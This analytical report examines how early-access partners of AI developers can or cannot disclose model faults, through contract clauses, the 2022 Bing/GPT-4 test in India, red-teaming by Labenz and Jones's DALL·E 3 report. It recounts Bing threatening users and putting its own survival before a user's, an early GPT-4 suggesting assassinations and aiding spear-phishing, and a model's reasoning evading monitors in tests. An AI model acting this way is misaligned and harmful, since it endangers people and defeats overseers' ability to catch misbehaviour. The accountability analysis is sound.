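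Neither developer makes an exception for a voluntary safety report to anyone else. If a law requires disclosure, an OpenAI customer may comply but must make reasonable efforts to warn OpenAI first. An Anthropic customer must also cooperate fully with the company's efforts "to prevent or narrow the scope of disclosure". Information can also come out through federal agencies, because the public can request their records under the Freedom of Information Act. Anthropic accepts in its government terms that the Act may force an agency to release information that Anthropic calls confidential. The agency must notify Anthropic beforehand so that the company can claim an exemption.

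### At launch, the developer chooses the quotations

OpenAI's publicity clause requires each side to get the other's written permission every time it wants to use the other's name or logo on its website or in its media or marketing materials, or make a public statement about their relationship. Read literally, this would stop a company from naming OpenAI in a warning on its own website, even after the model's release. A court might read the clause more narrowly, as a rule about advertising, but a small integrator would have to pay a lawyer to find out. It could send OpenAI a favorable quotation, which OpenAI would gladly approve, without legal advice.

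Before May 2024, Anthropic had a similar rule, under which neither it nor a customer could speak publicly about the customer's use of its services without the other's permission. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), in force from 1 May, let Anthropic name its customers without asking. Anthropic later gave them a way to opt out.

The current clause in the standard terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Publicity and Logo Use*, also requires customers to "consider in good faith" any request for a quotation from an executive about the customer's "motivation for using the Services". A company asked why it uses Claude will naturally talk about what Claude does well. Customers may decline, and they may have discussed the faults at length in private. But the clause lets Anthropic ask for praise without giving customers a similar way to have their criticism published.

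The same change also means that customers no longer need Anthropic's permission to talk about how they use a released model, so a company that finds a fault in Claude after launch can write about it under its own name. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the same company would have to worry about the publicity clause.

Partners have even less control over the reports they send privately. OpenAI may use a customer's feedback "without restriction or compensation", which on its face would let OpenAI describe the fault in a system card or omit it without the partner's agreement. The partner can't publish the finding itself until launch.

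### After launch, benchmark bans can hide how common a fault is

Some software companies go further and restrict what customers may publish about products already on sale. The practice began after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests of several database systems in 1983. Oracle's system did badly, and its co-founder, Larry Ellison, reportedly complained to the head of DeWitt's department. Oracle then forbade customers to publish test results without its permission, and other database companies copied the rule, which became known as the DeWitt clause.

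The main harm of a ban on publishing benchmarks of AI models would be that the public would know less about how often the models fail. A law firm could still complain that a product had invented a clause in one of its contracts. But it could not publish a table showing that one model did so in 12 of 100,000 contracts and another in 2, because that would be a benchmark. The public would hear anecdotes about both models but couldn't tell which failed more often.

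Neither OpenAI's 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's government terms contain a DeWitt clause, which bars customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's permission. In the early 2020s, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud let customers publish tests of their cloud services if the customers gave enough detail for others to repeat the tests and let the cloud company test their own products in return. These terms matter because Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, where customers must follow the cloud company's rules as well as Anthropic's.

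A duty to make tests repeatable seems fair for a released model. For an unreleased one it achieves little.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement limits how customers may test its models. It forbids them to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", as much red-teaming does. A partner that runs into a failure during ordinary work has broken no rule, but one that tries to defeat the model's safeguards without OpenAI's agreement may be in breach even before it finds a failure.

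### A fault found a week before launch

Suppose the contract-review company is testing an unreleased OpenAI model in October 2025 under the Services Agreement, with no added terms in its order form. A week before the model launches, the company finds the invented clauses.

| Audience | Before launch | After launch, if the fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everything it has found | Everything it has found |
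| Its own customers | A general warning to check the output, or news of a delay | The specific fault, shown on the released model |
| A regulator | Only what the law requires, with notice to OpenAI where possible | The specific fault, as public information |
| The press | Nothing about the model | The specific fault, but any statement about its relationship with OpenAI needs permission |

The company can tell OpenAI everything, though it must be careful with its customers' documents. A contract from a law firm probably contains a client's secrets, so the company should reproduce the fault with an invented contract before it sends a transcript. It should also ask OpenAI in writing for permission to warn its customers, which the agreement allows OpenAI to give. If OpenAI refuses, the company at least has a record of the request.

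The law firms that use the product are the company's customers, not its employees, contractors or agents, so the company can't tell them about the fault before launch, even if they promise to keep it secret. It can tell them that AI systems make mistakes and that they should check every clause. (Anthropic requires its customers to give users a similar warning about factual claims.) But a lawyer who has read the same general warning in every AI product is unlikely to guess that this model invents clauses. The company can also decide not to ship, and can announce a delay without revealing which model caused it.

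Calling a regulator would be risky. The company may disclose what the law requires. That plainly includes documents demanded by a legal order, but it doesn't include a voluntary tip unless a statute protects it. If the company believes that OpenAI has read the clause too strictly, it won't get a ruling before the launch in seven days, because the agreement allows sixty days for informal talks before either side can begin arbitration.

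After launch, the company can run its invented contract through the public model and describe what happens. It can also give the transcript to a reporter, who is not bound by the early-access contract and may name OpenAI. But the confidentiality and publicity clauses both apply if the company wants to add that it found the fault during early access and reported it a week before launch. The public could learn from those details whether OpenAI knew about the fault when it released the model.

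### What a breach costs, and who pays for the fault

The most immediate risk for a partner that talks too early is losing access. OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates the agreement, and it may change a preview service at any time without notice, even without a violation. Anthropic's 2024 terms allowed it to end a contract without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement normally excludes claims for lost profits but allows them when a customer breaches confidentiality. Damages are still capped at what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. If the contract-review company had paid $300,000 and a careless email cost OpenAI $5 million, OpenAI could recover at most $300,000. The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that this includes a deliberate public warning, so the company may be less protected if it warns the public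 than if it leaks by accident. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap other damages at a year's fees, with no exception for a breach of confidentiality.

If the contract-review company keeps quiet and the fault harms a law firm, the developer pays little or nothing. OpenAI accepts no liability for preview services. Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less. OpenAI's customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues it over their applications. If a law firm sued OpenAI over an invented clause, the contract-review company might therefore have to pay for OpenAI's defence.

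Together these terms raise the legal cost, K, of exactly the sort of deliberate warning that would help other people's customers.

### Which reasons for secrecy expire at release

Developers have good reasons to keep some of what partners see confidential, and the reasons last for different lengths of time.

An unreleased model is unfinished, and a public report on a test version could mislead people who will only use the released one. If every odd transcript ended up in the news, partners might also stop sending rough findings, or developers might stop sharing early models. These reasons for confidentiality mostly stop applying at release. Readers need to know about any fault that remains, and an account of one that has gone does the developer little harm as long as it says which version had the fault.

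For exploitable faults the timing is almost the reverse. Few people could misuse a published jailbreak while only a few vetted companies can use the model, but anyone could once it is released. Secrecy about the method is therefore most valuable from launch until the developer has fixed the fault, and a rule that lifted all confidentiality at release would end that secrecy just when it is most needed. Security researchers commonly handle this by giving a vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to make a repair before they publish. A partner could also reveal that a jailbreak exists, and how serious it is, without explaining how it works.

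A model's name, price and launch date stop being secret when the developer announces them. Its training methods and internal design may stay valuable for years, but a partner that sees only inputs and outputs seldom knows them. If the contract-review company said that an OpenAI model invents clauses, it would reveal nothing about how OpenAI trains its models.

Most of the reasons for keeping an ordinary fault like that one secret no longer apply by the end of launch day. But the standard terms set no date after which a partner may describe what it saw before launch.

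## The early record: Microsoft, Waymark and OpenAI's models, 2022 to 2024

In June 2024 Microsoft confirmed that in 2022 it had given some Bing users in India answers from an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 fifteen months before the confirmation, and most of the good reasons for keeping the test secret had long since ceased to apply. The Indian test and the Bing launch that followed are the best-documented early case of a partner seeing a major model's failures before the public did. Two individuals also gave accounts from these years. Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark was an OpenAI customer, tested GPT-4 in 2022, and Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, reported a flaw in OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 in December 2023.

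The evidence comes from company documents, sworn testimony and the press. A company document shows what the company claimed on a given date, though the company chose the wording. A witness in court can be punished for lying but may be repeating what a colleague said. Reporters can uncover information that neither companies nor courts publish, often by relying on unnamed sources.

### The Deployment Safety Board

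Microsoft and OpenAI had a procedure that should have caught a misbehaving model before it reached users. Microsoft (2023) described it in a statement of its safety policies for the UK AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October 2023. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment" (use in a product such as Bing). Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including any adversarial tests, and the joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed the documentation. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

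Microsoft said that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them, and that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not say in that statement when the board reviewed GPT-4 or what it decided. The statement would be true even if the review took place in January 2023, after Indian users had tried the model.

The arrangement's one obvious strength was that neither company could approve a model alone. But both companies wanted the launch, and Microsoft alone controlled which model answered Bing queries. If Microsoft skipped the review, the board would find out only if someone at Microsoft mentioned it or users complained.

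### The complaint of 23 November 2022

A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor in February 2023 that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The chatbot was code-named Sydney. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, someone complained on 23 November 2022, in the title of a post on Microsoft's public support forum, Microsoft Answers, that the chatbot was misbehaving.

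The chatbot became rude after the user, who posted as Deepa Gupta, told it that a humanoid robot named Sophia was better. When Gupta threatened to report it to Microsoft, it answered that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. It also said that a tweet by Elon Musk about his purchase of Twitter was a hoax. Another user, who said he had access from the second week of December to the first week of January, added an exchange in which the chatbot called him gullible and itself intelligent.

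Windows Central pointed out that Gupta had sworn at the chatbot and threatened it. The exchange is therefore weaker evidence of how the chatbot responded to polite users, but it still matters because many people swear at software and Microsoft was about to offer the chatbot worldwide.

By the end of that day Gupta had noticed the failure, attributed it to the chatbot and reported it publicly, which is all a user can do. But the Microsoft representative who replied asked whether the post was "regarding a Bing issue", and hardly anyone outside the forum seems to have known about the thread until Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic, found it after the February launch. Although the complaint was public for almost three months, in practice it helped other users about as much as a private report that a company ignores.

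It is also unclear which model wrote the insults. Microsoft was running chat features on several models in those years, and Gupta could not have known which one was answering. Later accounts place an early GPT-4 in the Indian tests sometime in 2022, but none ties it to this conversation. The complaint still shows that a Microsoft chatbot behaved in November 2022 much as Bing would the following February.

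### The launch of February 2023

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within ten days, Time magazine reported that the chatbot had threatened some of them. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had published its internal instructions, that he was a threat and that it would probably put its own survival before his. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, published a long conversation in which it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, because the chatbot was most likely to misbehave in long ones, but soon began to raise the limit.

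When asked why nobody had seen this coming, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of search, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had apparently missed some cases. Two forum posts are easy to miss, but if one in a hundred users who got such a reply posted about it (an invented figure), two posts would represent about 200 replies.

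Parakhin's correction suggests that a support worker had the complaint but didn't understand it, and that the people who would have understood it never saw it. This is a more ordinary explanation than Windows Central's, which was that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent. A large partner can hold evidence of a failure without anyone in charge of the launch knowing, so its executives can deny the failure in good faith.

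Microsoft at first described the model behind Bing only as a new OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT. It confirmed that the model was GPT-4 on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. Until then, neither users nor anyone else outside the two companies could say with confidence that Bing's behaviour was evidence about GPT-4.

In October 2023, Microsoft gave its fullest account of how it had tested Bing Chat. Microsoft and OpenAI had first red-teamed the model extensively. A team of experts from several disciplines had then attacked the application in numerous rounds before the limited preview, and other testers had looked for harms that might arise without hostile intent. Microsoft also built partly automated systems to measure jailbreaks, harmful content and unsupported claims.

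In its statement, Microsoft listed a cap on the number of exchanges, "to limit conversational drift", among its steps to manage risk. It did not mention that it had imposed the cap only after the chatbot had threatened users. Microsoft also cited its gradual release, which let it fix emerging problems before more people had access. That is a fair defence of the February preview, but it works less well for India, where users had already reported the problem.

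### What the companies said about the missing approval

The first sign of a disagreement between Microsoft and OpenAI came in June 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down in adding OpenAI's technology to Bing. OpenAI had warned of inaccurate or strange answers, according to the report, but Microsoft had gone ahead. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter, and readers can't tell which company they came from. That matters because the report presented OpenAI as the cautious partner, which suited OpenAI.

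A year later the New York Times published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said that some of his colleagues had believed Microsoft was testing an unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022, and that he had heard the test lacked the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Kokotajlo had refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, which put his shares, worth about $1.7 million, at risk. His willingness to risk that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that the people who told him about the approval were right.

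Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first told the Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft said that it had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. This reversal is the strongest single piece of evidence that the approval was missing, because a company seldom gains by contradicting its own denial.

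The New Yorker returned to the episode in April 2026, in an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), on memos compiled by OpenAI staff. According to the summary in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded without clearance.

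A month later, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She told the jury on 7 May 2026 that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the board had reviewed it. She added that the model itself posed no huge risk.

| Date | Who | Kind of evidence | Model used in India | Board approval beforehand |
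|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft, to Semafor | Company statement | "Earlier models" | Not addressed |
| October 2023 | Microsoft | Policy document | Not addressed | GPT-4 reviewed, no date given |
| June 2024 | Kokotajlo, to the New York Times | Former employee, second-hand | GPT-4, colleagues believed | No |
| June 2024 | Microsoft, first reply | Company statement | No OpenAI model | Disputed |
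| June 2024 | Microsoft, later reply | Company statement | Early GPT-4, in some results | No |
| April 2026 | The New Yorker | Press investigation | GPT-4 | No |
| May 2026 | Campbell | Sworn testimony | A version of GPT-4 | No |

Some of Campbell's testimony did not help Musk, whose lawyers had called her, and that may be a reason not to discount what she said against OpenAI. Her remark about the size of the risk did not help his case, and SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider report, says she conceded that Musk's own company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety. She was critical of Microsoft too, testifying that she had signed a letter asking for Altman's return in 2023 only because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

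If Campbell was right about the risk, the Indian test itself did little damage. It matters because Microsoft could easily bypass the one formal check the two companies had agreed on, and because the public didn't find out for a long time.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew

The accounts agree much less about OpenAI. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of the New Yorker, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, yet OpenAI advised against it. Both can be true if the advice came from staff who assumed that Microsoft had followed it, or if "leadership" means OpenAI's board of directors rather than its executives. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, reportedly heard about the test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. He may have known about the test and left it out, or nobody may have told him.

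The trial did not clear this up. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley, in a video deposition, spoke of "real doubts" about whether directors could trust what Altman told them. According to SarkariForms, she also said that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. But OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a year after the Bing test. The SarkariForms report probably combines two separate complaints about skipped reviews, so it would be a mistake to use McCauley's words as testimony about the 2022 test.

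The testimony of David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, is even weaker on this point because he was giving an opinion about facts he had been asked to assume. Musk's lawyer asked him about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without the safety review. Schizer answered that it would be a big problem "if the CEO is withholding that information". The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict isn't evidence of who knew about the test in India.

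Kokotajlo's account reflects worst on OpenAI. If the joint safety board heard before the launch that Bing was behaving strangely, OpenAI's representatives on the board heard it too, and both companies let the launch proceed. The Wall Street Journal's account of a worried OpenAI and an impatient Microsoft would still be accurate, but it would omit that OpenAI had known of a concrete failure and said nothing in public.

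### Microsoft as a cause of the failure

Microsoft had helped to produce the failure it could report, unlike the contract-review company in the earlier example, which found a fault in another company's model. OpenAI trained the model, but Microsoft built a product around it, allowed conversations long enough for it to go wrong, gave Indian users an early version without the agreed review, and overlooked their complaints.

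A partner in that position also has to weigh the blame it may face if it speaks. In the example, the company gained by disclosing a fault if the chance that the fault would surface anyway was above 45%. Suppose that disclosure also exposes the partner's own mistakes, which adds 5 units to the 10 it already loses by disclosing. The threshold rises to (15 − 1) / 20, or 70%. The figure is invented, but in general, the more a partner contributed to a failure, the less willing it will be to describe it.

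In February 2023, Microsoft attributed the trouble with its search engine to long conversations. This explanation was accurate, and it was also the one that did the least damage to either company. Microsoft might have deflected blame by saying that OpenAI's model was hard to control, but it had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year. Criticizing the model would have hurt that investment as well as the search engine, and would have raised the question of why Microsoft had launched it.

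OpenAI was not a neutral witness to Microsoft's conduct either, because it needed Microsoft's money and computers and had given Microsoft the model. When a developer and its partner share responsibility for a failure and one reports it privately to the other, both can have reasons not to make the report public.

### Nathan Labenz and Waymark

While Microsoft was preparing Bing, Waymark, a much smaller OpenAI customer, was testing the same model. Waymark makes software that produces video advertisements, and in August 2022 it was about to appear on OpenAI's website as an early adopter. Labenz described the episode in November 2023 in the essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published under the name Nathan. The essay, including its quotations from OpenAI, is his account alone.

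OpenAI emailed Labenz access at nine one evening and encouraged him to explore new products beyond Waymark's existing uses. By the early hours he was writing that the technology would change everything, and in a customer interview he told OpenAI that he preferred the model to a human doctor. The OpenAI staff he spoke to seemed less sure that it would be useful for office work. This was a normal exchange between a developer and a launch customer, and if Labenz had stopped there, he would have left only praise.

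Labenz asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI added him to its red team. He was not impressed by it. Only half of its roughly 30 members were active, most had little skill in writing prompts, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. Labenz worked unpaid for two months, at 80 hours a week by his own estimate, or roughly 700 hours in total. Lauren Kahn spent about ten hours on the same model. At two minutes per conversation, 700 hours would give him about an 88% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

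The first version that OpenAI gave Labenz tried to satisfy any request, however vile. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it proposed assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI later gave him a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but it also failed to do so when he asked about killing as many people as possible. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, lists Labenz among the red-teamers and shows an early version answering a question of this type, which the released model refused.

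Labenz nevertheless told OpenAI that he supported the launch, because he thought the good would far outweigh the bad. He was worried about the next model. He reported that OpenAI did not have GPT-4 under control, and that he had seen no sign during the red-team project that the company could control something stronger. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for release. OpenAI thanked him for the feedback and said it couldn't discuss the matter.

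### From the red team to the board

Labenz then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who suggested that he speak to a member of OpenAI's board. The director he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. This astonished Labenz, who had gained access to it through a customer preview more than two months earlier.

Another member of the red team told OpenAI about the conversation. OpenAI called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him from the project, saying he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI". Labenz writes that staff told the director not to trust him, and that the director thanked him and said the board would handle the matter from then on.

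OpenAI had some justification for removing Labenz. He had discussed an unreleased model with friends outside the company, which any standard confidentiality clause would forbid. But he had also gone to an OpenAI director, whose job was to oversee the company, and this was as close to a private report as he could get once the staff had stopped answering his questions. By removing him, OpenAI lost a tester who had worked hundreds of hours without pay. It also gave the other red-teamers, if they heard about it, a reason not to take concerns to the board.

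OpenAI withdrew Labenz's early access after he had relayed safety concerns, and gave his conversations about the model as the reason. In the Windsurf and Cursor disputes, the developers instead cited who owned the customer. As far as Labenz reports, he lost only his place on the red team, and nothing in his account suggests that OpenAI punished Waymark.

Labenz considered going to a major newspaper or a member of Congress and decided to wait. A few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and with safeguards that he found far better than any he had seen on the red team. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was being careful and gave it the benefit of the doubt.

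He published his full account about a year after losing access, and only after OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman in November 2023. He had waited because he did not want to advertise criminal uses and was worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. By the time he published, he expected the general confusion at the company to protect him from that damage.

This is unusually direct evidence of why a partner keeps quiet, since partners who stay silent seldom explain why. Labenz had his own incentives to tell the story. He hosts a podcast about AI, and the essay came out in a week when everyone in the industry wanted to know what had happened at OpenAI. But he also praised the company's products and safety work at length, and he was still a customer who wanted good relations with it. The emphasis he put on his support for the launch also suggests that he wasn't trying to settle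 a score.

One fault that Labenz found in 2022 remained after the delay. GPT-4 would help with spear-phishing, in which a fraudster tailors messages to a particular victim. He wrote that his original request had worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it but would still help if he asked more subtly. In his view, OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost but had chosen other priorities. By then GPT-4 had been on sale for eight months, and its users had no way of knowing that a red-teamer had reported the problem before launch.

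### Shane Jones and DALL·E 3

Jones was an engineering manager at Microsoft who tested image generators in his spare time, not as part of his job. On 1 December 2023 he told Microsoft that he had found a way to get past the safeguards of DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image tools. His obstacle was his employer rather than the confidentiality of an early-access agreement, because the model was already public.

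According to Jones's January 2024 account, published by GeekWire, Microsoft told him to take the matter to OpenAI, and he did. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's directors to withdraw DALL·E 3 until the company had dealt with the risk. He informed his superiors at Microsoft. His manager soon told him that the legal department wanted the letter taken down at once and would explain why by email. Jones deleted the letter but said he never received the explanation.

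On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and the attorney general of Washington State. A few days earlier, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread widely online, and reporters had linked them to users of a Microsoft image tool. Jones presented this as the sort of abuse he had warned about. Nobody has shown that the people who made the images used the flaw he had reported.

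OpenAI and Microsoft both disputed Jones's account of the flaw. OpenAI said it had investigated his report as soon as it arrived on 1 December and had confirmed that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. It added that it filtered explicit material out of the training data and ran further checks on requests and finished images. Microsoft said its own teams had reached the same conclusion about its image products. One of its senior product leaders had passed the report to OpenAI, and the company had recommended that Jones use its internal channels so that it could test his claims before he made them public.

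An outsider could not tell who was right. Jones sensibly did not publish the details that others needed to check the claim, since the same details could have been misused. Microsoft and OpenAI were better equipped to test the claim and had a strong interest in the answer.

His next complaint was easier to check. On 6 March 2024, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He said that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image tool, produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to harmless requests, and that he had spent months urging the company to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. He also objected to Microsoft offering the app as suitable for all ages. CNBC reporters tried the tool and got similar images. Microsoft repeated that employees should use its internal channels and thanked Jones for his efforts to make the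 technology safer. Within days it blocked some of the requests he had criticised.

The March complaint is much better evidence than the December one. Anyone with the app could repeat the test, and Microsoft's change to the filters suggests it accepted at least part of the criticism. The March evidence doesn't show who was right about the flaw in DALL·E 3, which was a separate claim.

### Why an employee may speak when the company does not

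Microsoft and Jones had access to the same product and gave the public different accounts of it. By criticizing it, Microsoft could lose customers, annoy its most important supplier and reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI. Jones faced none of those risks, but he could lose his job, and his employer had more power over him than a developer has over most of its partners. A message from his manager was enough to make him delete the letter.

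A company can also learn more about a fault than an employee can. It can check its whole product, consult the developer and count how often the fault occurs, whereas an employee may have seen twenty bad pictures on a screen at home. So a company's denial deserves some weight when the company explains what it tested, despite its conflict of interest. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published enough about its investigation of Jones's December report for others to judge it.

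Another advantage of employees as witnesses is their number. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows of a fault has a 0.5% chance of going public and decides independently. The chance that at least one does so is then about 10% if 20 people know and about 63% if 200 do. Colleagues with the same manager and the same fear for their jobs do not decide independently, but a company of Microsoft's size will still find it harder to keep a failure secret than a small integrator will.

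Gupta, Labenz and Jones each described something they had seen themselves. Kokotajlo's information was weaker because he was repeating what he had heard about the approval. The company could settle the matter, but did so only after denying the story to a newspaper.

In a small company, the interests of the firm and its staff may be the same. Labenz called Waymark "my company", and he feared for his relationship with OpenAI partly because the business relied on it as a supplier. Jones waited two weeks before he posted his letter and about two months before he wrote to lawmakers, while Labenz waited a year.

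## What partners have said in public about the models they use

Labenz and Jones each spoke for themselves. When a company comments on a model it got early, it is often on release day, in a quotation in the developer's own announcement. Two launches in September 2026 provide examples. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

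### Six customers at two launches

OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes customers including Cognition, Higgsfield AI, Harvey and Jane Street. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes two customers who tried Opus 5.5, Clio and Deloitte Consulting. None of these six mentions a fault in the new model.

| Customer | Business | New model | Compared with | Praised for |
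|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Devin, a coding agent | Astra | No named model | Clearer test videos and reports |
| Higgsfield AI | Tools for making videos | Astra | Other models, unnamed | Using up to 20% fewer tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) |
| Harvey | Software for lawyers | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better work on complex legal tasks |
| Jane Street | Trading | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Code that needs fewer revisions |
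| Clio | Software for law firms | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | More than 18 hours of unattended work |
| Deloitte Consulting | Consulting | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Finding more bugs in code reviews |

The six quotations come from two launches and were not drawn at random, so they serve only as illustrations. Even in a random sample of six launch endorsements, there would be about a 9% chance that none mentioned a fault if a third of all endorsements did.

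Most of these companies had their own products to sell. Cognition was adding Astra to Devin on launch day, so its praise for Astra also advertised Devin, and Higgsfield promised its own customers better results. Jane Street is a partial exception because it makes its money from trading rather than from AI products. Its quotation is as favourable as the others, so the partners' own sales can't fully explain the praise.

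### How a developer gets a page without complaints

Selection probably explains more. The developer decides who gets the model early, whom to ask for a quotation and how much of it to print, while the partner decides what it is willing to say in public. Complaints can drop out at any of these points without anyone trying to suppress them, because a developer has little reason to ask an unhappy customer to help with a launch. Anthropic was fairly open about this when it introduced its customers' comments on Opus 4.6 as "some of the things" they had told the company.

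Suppose a developer has 200 early partners, half of whom have a fault to report, and wants six quotations for an announcement. If it picked six partners at random and printed everything they said, the chance of getting no complaints would be about 1.4%. But if it looks for satisfied partners, it has 100 to choose from. Even if nine in ten partners had complaints, the other 20 would be more than enough. A page of praise is therefore almost as likely for a model that most partners found faulty as for one that most found sound.

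Harvey, Jane Street, Clio and Deloitte all compared the new model with an older one from the same developer. Harvey could have told readers more. In February 2026 it gave Anthropic a score for Opus 4.6 on its BigLaw Bench tasks. In September it gave OpenAI a favourable comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the quotation in OpenAI's announcement does not include Astra's score on the same tasks, which a law firm choosing between Claude and GPT would like to see.

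Clio came closest to saying that Opus 5.5 had no faults. Sean Heintz, one of its software developers, said he was "struggling to find anything negative to say". He was describing a single large task, which the model worked on overnight across six code repositories. If a fault spoiled one such task in ten, a developer who tried only one would have a 90% chance of missing it. Heintz also said the result needed "minimal reworking", so there was presumably something to correct.

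A week after the Astra launch, OpenAI published a second post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, for business customers. OpenAI wrote that customers were already putting the model to work "within the first few days of rollout", then repeated Cognition's quotation from the original announcement, which still described the launch-day integration as under way. By then Cognition had presumably learned more about Astra from its users, but readers got the company's opinion from before those users had tried the model.

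A more charitable explanation for all this praise is that the developer may have fixed the faults that early users reported. Paulo Arruda, an engineer at Shopify, said of his reports that Anthropic "listens and iterates". Statements of two or three sentences also leave little room for a careful account of a model's weaknesses. But readers cannot tell whether the developer fixed the problem a partner reported, ignored the complaint, or left it out.

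Alexandre Pesant of Lovable acknowledged that new models have faults. He told Anthropic that early access was "always a bit of a race to discover the new rough edges", but the article on Opus 4.6 gives no examples.

### Faults in the developers' own words

In these announcements, information about the new models' faults comes mainly from the companies selling the models. OpenAI wrote that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's when the models were instructed to evade monitoring in tests. Developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour that its final answer might hide. OpenAI also warned that its new safety checks could interrupt legitimate work.

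Its results include failure rates from two internal tests. On a test of how safely models use a computer, with tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, Astra produced unintended outcomes 2.4% of the time, down from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a hallucination test, Astra's rate was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated test of behaviour but "still has limits", and refers readers to the system card for details. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it warned that the model could think too long about simple tasks, adding cost and delay, and recommended a lower effort setting.

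Some of these faults are hard for a customer to see. Harvey's lawyers, for example, would have little reason to test whether Astra could hide its reasoning from a monitor. But a company using the model for ordinary work could easily notice an interrupted task or a slow answer to a simple question. The developers may be franker than their customers because they can present a fault alongside a figure that shows improvement, and because they have to discuss many of the same results in the system card. They would have less control over a customer's complaint in the announcement.

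### Complaints about the previous model

The faults that customers described at these launches were in the models they were replacing. Heintz said that Opus 5 reached milestones more slowly than Opus 5.5, needed more reworking and wrote long, prose-heavy comments in its code. Deloitte's figures imply that Opus 5 missed 44% of the known bugs in its code reviews. Anthropic reported that when it asked the two models to make every page of a web app load faster, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved.

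A programmer would want to know about a fault such as an unrequested change in behaviour before using a model. Anthropic had released Opus 5 in July, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described an engineer at a trading firm who used it to build a market data feed in one session, a task that previous models could not complete at all. Two months later, in September, Opus 5 was the example of what had gone wrong before.

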